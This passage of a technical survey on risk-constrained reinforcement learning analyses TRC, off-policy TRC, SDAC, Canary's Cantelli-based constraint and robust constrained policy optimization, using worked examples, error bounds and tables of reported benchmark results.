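$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_{\pi'})\le L^C_\pi+k_\alpha\sqrt{L^S_\pi-(L^C_\pi)^2}+\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\frac{\gamma\epsilon_C}{1-\gamma}+\frac{k_\alpha\,\epsilon_{\text{CVaR}}}{(1+\gamma)\,\sigma(\pi')}\Big)D.$$

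The constant $\epsilon_{\text{CVaR}}$ combines the largest average advantages with the largest expected cost. The proof squares an inequality whose smaller side can be negative, so it is valid only when the error allowance for the mean cost is no larger than the predicted cost. At ordinary discount factors, the allowance is often far larger than the predicted cost.

Following CPO, TRC drops the term in $D$ and limits the average KL divergence instead:

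$$\max_{\pi'}\;L_\pi(\pi')\quad\text{subject to}\quad L^C_\pi+k_\alpha\sqrt{L^S_\pi-(L^C_\pi)^2}\le d,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi')\le\delta.$$

Linearizing the risk constraint gives a single gradient,

$$b=\Big(1-\frac{k_\alpha J_C}{\sigma}\Big)b_C+\frac{k_\alpha}{2\sigma}\,b_S,$$

where $b_C$ and $b_S$ are the gradients of the two surrogates. CPO's dual then gives the step. If no step can meet the limit, TRC lowers the approximate CVaR as far as the trust region allows.

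### A missing interaction between costs

TRC's surrogate for the mean square has a flaw that small policy updates do not remove. The middle term of the recursion multiplies a cost by the expected cost of the later steps. An update also changes that expected cost, but $A_S^\pi$ still uses the current policy's values.

Suppose every run has a cost of 1 at the first step and, with probability 0.1, another cost of 1 at the second, without discounting. An update raises this probability to 0.15. The mean square of the total cost rises from 1.30 to 1.45, but the surrogate predicts 1.35 because it leaves out the product of the two costs. With $k_\alpha=1.65$, the constrained risk then appears to fall from 1.59 to 1.42, when it actually rises to 1.74.

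Kim and Oh's error term covers this omission, but they drop the term, assuming that a small policy change makes it negligible. The omitted part shrinks only in proportion to the policy change, as the predicted change does, so a smaller policy change doesn't make it negligible by comparison. The omitted part is zero if no run incurs a cost at more than one time step, but in TRC's experiments the cost was a smooth function of the distance to hazards and was positive at every time step.

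### TRC's trials

Kim and Oh tested TRC with five seeds on Safety Gym goal tasks with eight hazards. The limit corresponded to a CVaR of 0.025 violations per time step. Their score divides the reward by one plus the number of violations, so it favours cautious policies. They ran CPO, which limits the expected cost, with three limits and reported the best result. WCSAC is a Lagrangian method with a CVaR constraint.

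| Robot | TRC: score | TRC: mean violations (CVaR) | CPO: score | CPO: mean violations (CVaR) | WCSAC: score | WCSAC: mean violations (CVaR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 12.9 | 0.003 (0.017) | 8.3 | 0.020 (0.058) | −0.2 | 0.016 (0.167) |
| Car | 15.6 | 0.002 (0.016) | 12.9 | 0.011 (0.041) | 5.6 | 0.003 (0.067) |
| Doggo | 11.1 | 0.004 (0.019) | 6.0 | 0.021 (0.056) | 10.5 | 0.001 (0.009) |

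CPO's mean cost stayed below 0.025 on all three robots while its CVaR was about twice that, which a limit on expected cost allows. However, Kim and Oh calculated these CVaRs with a formula that assumes costs are normally distributed, so the table doesn't show whether TRC controlled the actual tail.

Kim and Oh also trained a controller in simulation for the Jackal, a real wheeled robot. TRC had no collisions in ten runs and CPO had four. This favours TRC, although a policy that collided in a quarter of its runs would still have about a 6 per cent chance of completing ten without a collision. They report that TRC scored 1.93 times as high as the second-best method on average. That average includes a ratio of 3.91 on the Jackal task and ratios between 1.06 and 1.55 for the three simulated robots.

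### Replayed data and an adaptive radius

TRC discards its data after each update. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (Kim and Oh, 2022) adapts TRC to reuse data from a replay buffer, which stores the experience of earlier policies. Treating this data as if it came from the current policy causes errors, because older policies chose different actions, visited different states and had different costs.

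In the two-gate example, suppose the current passing probability is 0.1 but the buffer comes from a policy that passed each gate with probability 0.02. The old runs would put the current cost return at 0.04 instead of 0.99. Off-policy TRC avoids this mistake by measuring the current cost on fresh runs and using the buffer only to predict changes:

$$L_{\mu,\pi}^C(\pi')=J_C(\pi)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\mu,\,a\sim\mu}\Big[\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}A_C^\pi(s,a)\Big],$$

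where $\mu$ is the policy that collected the data. The surrogate for the mean square has the same form. The ratio corrects for the old policy's actions, but the states still come from $d^\mu$. In the example, the cart seldom reached the second gate under the old policy, so the surrogate underestimates the effect of a change there. With a cost limit of 3, it would allow a passing probability of 0.269 and a true cost return of 7.17, compared with 4.02 for CPO with fresh data.

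The error bound shows why. For the mean cost, the allowance is

$$\frac{4\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,D(\mu,\pi')\,D(\pi,\pi'),$$

where each $D$ is the largest total variation in any state, and $\epsilon_C$ is here the largest absolute cost advantage of any single action. With fresh data, both distances shrink as the step gets shorter. With replayed data, the first stays positive, so the error shrinks only in proportion to the step.

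Kim and Oh therefore make the trust region smaller when the buffer is out of date. If $K$ is the average KL divergence between $\mu$ and the current policy, the new radius is

$$\delta+\frac K2-\sqrt{K\Big(\delta+\frac K4\Big)}.$$

The radius is $\delta$ when the data are fresh, $0.38\delta$ when $K=\delta$ and $0.08\delta$ when $K=10\delta$. The smaller radius keeps the policy near its data, but learning would almost stop if the data were very old.

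In the trials, off-policy TRC had higher scores and fewer total violations than the earlier methods on every task. A version of TRC that treated replayed data as current had more violations than off-policy TRC. On the point robot's goal task, increasing the time steps sampled per update from 2,000 to 10,000 reduced violations over training from 85,211 to 27,951, but also lowered the return from 17.1 to 14.6.

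Setting $\alpha=1$ turns the method into an off-policy version of CPO, which allows a direct test of the CVaR constraint. With $\alpha=0.125$, the method had fewer violations than with $\alpha=1$ on three of the five simulated benchmark tasks and a similar number on the other two, where the robots were harder to stabilize. Scores were broadly similar except on HalfCheetah, where the version without risk aversion ($\alpha=1$) did better.

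### Learning the whole distribution

Kim and colleagues, whose gradient integration handles several violated limits at once, replaced the separate predictions of the mean and mean square with a critic for the whole cost distribution. For each state and action, the critic estimates $M$ quantiles at evenly spaced levels. To learn the quantile at level $\tau$, it minimizes a loss that weights underestimates by $\tau$ and overestimates by $1-\tau$. At $\tau=0.9$, an underestimate gets nine times the weight of an overestimate of the same size, which pushes the prediction up until only about a tenth of the outcomes lie above it.

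For the erratic arm's ten runs and $M=5$, the levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. At each level, a range of values minimizes the loss, and at 0.9 that range runs from 20 to 50. Taking the midpoints gives the quantiles 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 7.5 and 35. Their mean is the correct 10, but their standard deviation is 12.7 instead of 14.4. A critic with few quantiles can therefore miss part of the tail.

The critic's training targets involve the same trade-off between bias and noise as GAE. Kim and colleagues mix the distributions obtained after one step, two steps and so on, with weights that decay by a factor $\lambda$ per step (unrelated to the dual variable) and correct for older policies. They build the mixture backwards from the end of a run and compress it to a fixed number of quantiles at each step to save memory. On the point robot's goal task, a larger $\lambda$ reduced violations but lowered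 the score.

Although the critic learns a whole distribution, the constraint uses only its mean and standard deviation:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z]+k_\alpha\,\mathrm{Std}[Z]\le d.$$

The highest quantiles could give a direct estimate of CVaR, but the trust-region update also requires a surrogate for how CVaR changes with the policy. Kim and colleagues instead use surrogates based on those of off-policy TRC.

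They concede that their measure is not a coherent risk measure, so it can penalize harmless uncertainty. Suppose one policy always costs 10, and another costs 10 in nine runs out of ten and nothing in the tenth. The second policy is never worse. Yet at $\alpha=0.25$, its mean of 9 and standard deviation of 3 give a value of 12.8, compared with 10 for the first. A limit of 12 would reject the second policy, even though it is safer and CVaR is 10 for both.

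Kim and colleagues tested the method, SDAC, on four Safety Gym tasks with five seeds. With $\alpha=0.25$, it met the limit on all four and had on average 1.78 times fewer violations during training than the next best method. With $\alpha=1$, its cost ended close to the limit on three tasks but above it on the one where a car presses buttons. SDAC was also safer than off-policy TRC in most cases. Kim and colleagues credit the distributional critic. The result fits this explanation, but other differences between the methods could also account for it.

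### Canary's limit on the probability of a violation

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* removes the normal assumption. Its method, Canary, aims to keep $\Pr(Z>d)\le\alpha$, which is the same as limiting the value at risk to $d$. Cantelli's inequality, which ASCPO applied to the largest cost in a run, here bounds the chance that the total cost exceeds $d$:

$$\Pr(Z>d)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(d-J_C)^2}\qquad\text{if }J_C<d.$$

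Requiring the right-hand side to be at most $\alpha$ gives Canary's two constraints:

$$B(\pi)=\Big(\frac1\alpha-1\Big)\sigma^2-(d-J_C)^2\le0,\qquad J_C\le d.$$

Without the limit on the mean, the constraint on $B$ could accept a policy whose cost is always above $d$. For example, at $\alpha=0.2$ and $d=5$, the steady arm has $B=4\times6-25=-1$, although all ten of its runs have costs above 5.

Together, the constraints require the limit to be at least $\sqrt{1/\alpha-1}$ standard deviations above the mean. The next table gives the lowest limit that each measure would accept for the two arms at $\alpha=0.2$:

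| Measure | Steady arm | Erratic arm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 10 | 10 |
| Value at risk | 12 | 9 |
| CVaR | 13.5 | 35 |
| CVaR under TRC's normal formula | 13.4 | 30.1 |
| Canary's constraints | 14.9 | 38.8 |

Canary is stricter than CVaR because it assumes the worst distribution with the same mean and variance. At $\alpha=0.02$, the level used in its trials, the limit must be 7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.4 under the CVaR formula for a normal distribution.

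### Accumulated cost as part of the state

Canary also needs a surrogate for the mean square, but it avoids TRC's missing interaction by keeping track of past costs. Let $y_t$ be the discounted cost accumulated before step $t$. Then

$$Z^2=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma^tC_t^2+2y_tC_t\big).$$

The term $2y_tC_t$ pairs each new cost with all the earlier ones. Adding $y_t$ and $\gamma^t$ to the state turns the bracket into an ordinary step cost, much as SCPO's running maximum did for the largest cost, so CPO's theory for discounted sums applies. In the earlier example with two possible costs, the second cost contributes $1+2=3$ to the square, and the surrogate gives the correct mean square, 1.45.

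The squared mean inside $B$ remains difficult because it is not the expected sum of any per-step cost. Canary replaces the mean with the ordinary cost surrogate and squares it.

### Canary's violation bound and recovery

Let $\epsilon_2$ be the counterpart of $\epsilon_C$ for the squared cost. For non-negative costs and a discount factor below 1, an exact update satisfies

$$B(\pi_{k+1})\le\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\bigg[\Big(\frac1\alpha-1\Big)\epsilon_2+2d\,\epsilon_C+\frac{2\epsilon_C}{\alpha}\Big(J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{\epsilon_C}{1-\gamma}\Big)\bigg].$$

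A smaller $\alpha$ makes the allowance larger. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$, $\alpha=0.02$, a limit of 100, a current cost return of 50 and $\epsilon_C=0.01$, the allowance is at least 74,200. A policy with no cost has $B=-10,000$, so the bound excludes very little. Canary's trials used undiscounted costs, for which this bound is infinite.

Like CPO's bound, this one leaves out estimation error, which can be large. For the erratic arm, the single run with a cost of 50 accounts for 81 per cent of the mean square. If a batch contained only the other nine runs, Canary would accept a limit of 17.0 instead of 38.8.

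When no step is predicted to meet both constraints, Canary chooses its update by a fixed order of priority:

| What the trust region allows | Update |
|---|---|
| Both constraints are within reach | Maximize return subject to both |
| Only the mean limit is within reach | Minimize the surrogate for $B$ while meeting the mean limit |
| The mean limit is out of reach | Minimize the surrogate for expected cost |

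The expected cost comes first because, when it is above the limit, raising it further can lower $B$. None of these updates guarantees that the true violation probability is at most $\alpha$.

### Estimates of very rare violations

When the permitted probability $\alpha$ is small, a batch contains little data about the tail. In a batch of 500 runs, an estimate of CVaR depends on about 10 runs at $\alpha=0.02$ and about one at $\alpha=0.002$. A direct count of violations has the same problem, but Canary's mean and mean square use every run with a positive cost.

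*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* expresses this through relative variance, the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. For $N$ runs, it grows in proportion to the following quantities:

| Estimate | Relative variance |
|---|---|
| Share of runs over the limit, with true probability $p$ | $1/(pN)$ |
| CVaR | $1/(\alpha N)$ |
| Canary's constraint, with a share $f$ of runs having any cost | $1/(fN)$ |

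The results hold for both the constraint and its gradient under several assumptions, one of which limits how unevenly the costs are spread among the runs that contribute to an estimate. In a simple grid task, the measured relative variances followed the same pattern, rising for the first two methods as $\alpha$ fell and staying flat for Canary.

Canary has no such advantage when most runs have no cost. Frequent small costs do not help much if they carry no information about the severe ones. Suppose 99 per cent of runs cost 1 and the rest cost 1,000. Every run has a cost, so $f=1$, but the rare runs account for almost all of the mean square. The relative variance of the estimated mean square is about $99/N$, roughly the same as for a direct count of the rare runs. This variance does not grow as $\alpha$ falls, but it is already high when $\alpha$ is large.

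### The price in reward

The trials compared Canary with unconstrained PPO, with a version of CPO that counts runs over the limit, and with CVaR-CPO, a trust-region method that limits CVaR using a distributional critic. They allowed at most 2 per cent of runs to exceed the limit. EcoAnt rewards a four-legged robot for speed and penalizes energy use, PointGoal is a navigation task with hazards, and IcyLake is the grid task. The figures are averages over 30 seeds in the second half of training.

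| Task | PPO: return | CPO: return | CPO: runs over limit | CVaR-CPO: return | CVaR-CPO: runs over limit | Canary: return | Canary: runs over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | 1,321 | 203 | 3.0% | 123 | 3.8% | 81 | 0.2% |
| PointGoal | 69.0 | 12.1 | 6.0% | 6.4 | 1.5% | 4.0 | 1.1% |
| IcyLake | 1.0 | 0.96 | 4.1% | 0.93 | 2.0% | 0.67 | 1.6% |

Canary met the probability limit in all seeds on EcoAnt and in 87 per cent on each of the other tasks. CVaR-CPO matched it on PointGoal with a higher average return, but met the limit in only 53 per cent of seeds on IcyLake and none on EcoAnt. Canary's advantage is therefore clearest on EcoAnt, but there it kept only 6 per cent of PPO's return and was ten times safer than required. A designer who could accept the full 2 per cent risk would have given up return for safety they did not need.

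On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every seed ended with $B$ above zero, so the policies violated Canary's own constraint. They usually met the probability limit, but only because the constraint is so conservative. In a sweep of $\alpha$ on IcyLake, actual violation rates were between a quarter and half of the permitted rate. Choosing a larger $\alpha$ might recover some reward, but it would give up the assurance from Cantelli's inequality.

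The same trials cast doubt on normal approximations such as TRC's. On EcoAnt, the limit was typically 6.1 standard deviations above the mean. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a violation would then be near one in a billion, but the observed rate was about two million times higher.

### Uncertain dynamics

All these methods estimate risk under the transition probabilities of the training environment, which may differ from those where a robot will work. Suppose a robot arm fails to brake in 1 per cent of simulated runs, at a cost of 100 each time. Its expected cost is 1, which is within a limit of 2. If the real floor is more slippery and the arm fails to brake in 3 per cent of runs, the expected cost rises to 3 and exceeds the limit.

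A CVaR limit gives some protection here, because CVaR is also the highest expected cost that can result from multiplying the probability of each run by at most $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha=1/3$, the simulated arm's CVaR is 3, so a CVaR limit of 2 would reject the policy before it reached the factory. But if the brakes never fail in simulation, CVaR is zero at every level, because reweighting the recorded runs cannot reveal a kind of failure that none of them contains.

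Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, address the problem through an uncertainty set $\mathcal P$ of possible transition probabilities. Their method, Robust Constrained Policy Optimization or RCPO, maximizes the worst-case return over this set while keeping the worst-case cost within its limit:

$$\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal P}J^P(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{P\in\mathcal P}J_C^P(\pi)\le d.$$

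The same reasoning applies when the constraint is a lower limit on a utility. The worst case for reward can differ from the worst case for cost. Giving each state-action pair its own separate set of possible outcomes makes the problem more tractable but can be too pessimistic. For example, it allows a floor to be slippery wherever that is most harmful, even if no real floor has such a pattern.

### How the bound changes

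Let $P'$ be the transition probabilities that are worst for the new policy's cost. The old policy's worst-case cost is at least its cost under $P'$, so

$$\max_PJ_C^P(\pi')-\max_PJ_C^P(\pi)\le J_C^{P'}(\pi')-J_C^{P'}(\pi).$$

Both terms on the right now use the same dynamics, so CPO's bound applies to them:

$$\max_PJ_C^P(\pi')-\max_PJ_C^P(\pi)\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi_{P'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^\pi_{C,P'}(s,a)\big]+\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_{C,P'}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi_{P'}}\Big[\sqrt{\tfrac12D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)[s]}\Big].$$

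Sun and colleagues prove the corresponding lower bound for reward. It has the same horizon factors as the CPO bound, but the states, advantages and $\epsilon_{C,P'}$ all depend on the new policy's worst case, which would be impractical to find for every candidate policy.

RCPO therefore uses the worst case for the current policy. If only one set of transition probabilities is worst for that policy, the resulting surrogate still matches the worst-case cost in value and gradient, so it is accurate for short enough steps. Over a longer step, the worst case can change. For simplicity, suppose only two models are possible, a wet floor and unusually heavy parts:

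| Policy | Cost on a wet floor | Cost with heavy parts | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Updated | 4 | 6 | 6 |

An update evaluated only on the wet floor appears to lower the cost from 5 to 4, but the worst-case cost rises to 6. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may no longer be a bound. They justify it by the fact that worst-case values change by at most a constant multiple of the change in policy, and from this they derive guarantees for worst-case reward and constraint violation at every update.

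### The robust update

RCPO first searches for the transition probabilities that are worst for the current policy's reward. In a small problem, it takes gradient steps and projects the probabilities back onto the uncertainty set after each step. In a large discrete problem, it can instead multiply each nominal probability by an exponential weight that depends on the next state, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the braking example, a weight of 3 on the failure state would raise its probability from 1 per cent to about 2.9 per cent.

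The policy then takes a trust-region step that improves reward under those dynamics. A second step projects the policy back towards the set of policies that meet the worst-case cost limit, as PCPO does in the setting without uncertainty. Sun and colleagues chose two steps because a direct robust version of CPO may have no solution when the current policy exceeds its limit.

They avoid the Lagrangian method partly because strong duality may fail when the dynamics are uncertain, so adjusting a multiplier may not lead to the best feasible policy. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) also addresses this problem.

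A real factory floor supplies data from only one set of dynamics, so a designer needs a simulator or learned model to generate data from the others. The designer also has to choose the uncertainty set. If the set allows brake failures in up to 2 per cent of runs, the arm's worst-case cost is 2 and the policy is acceptable, but the real failure rate of 3 per cent still breaks the limit. If the set allows 5 per cent, the worst-case cost is 5, and the arm has to work more slowly or keep farther from the walkway even if the real floor is dry.
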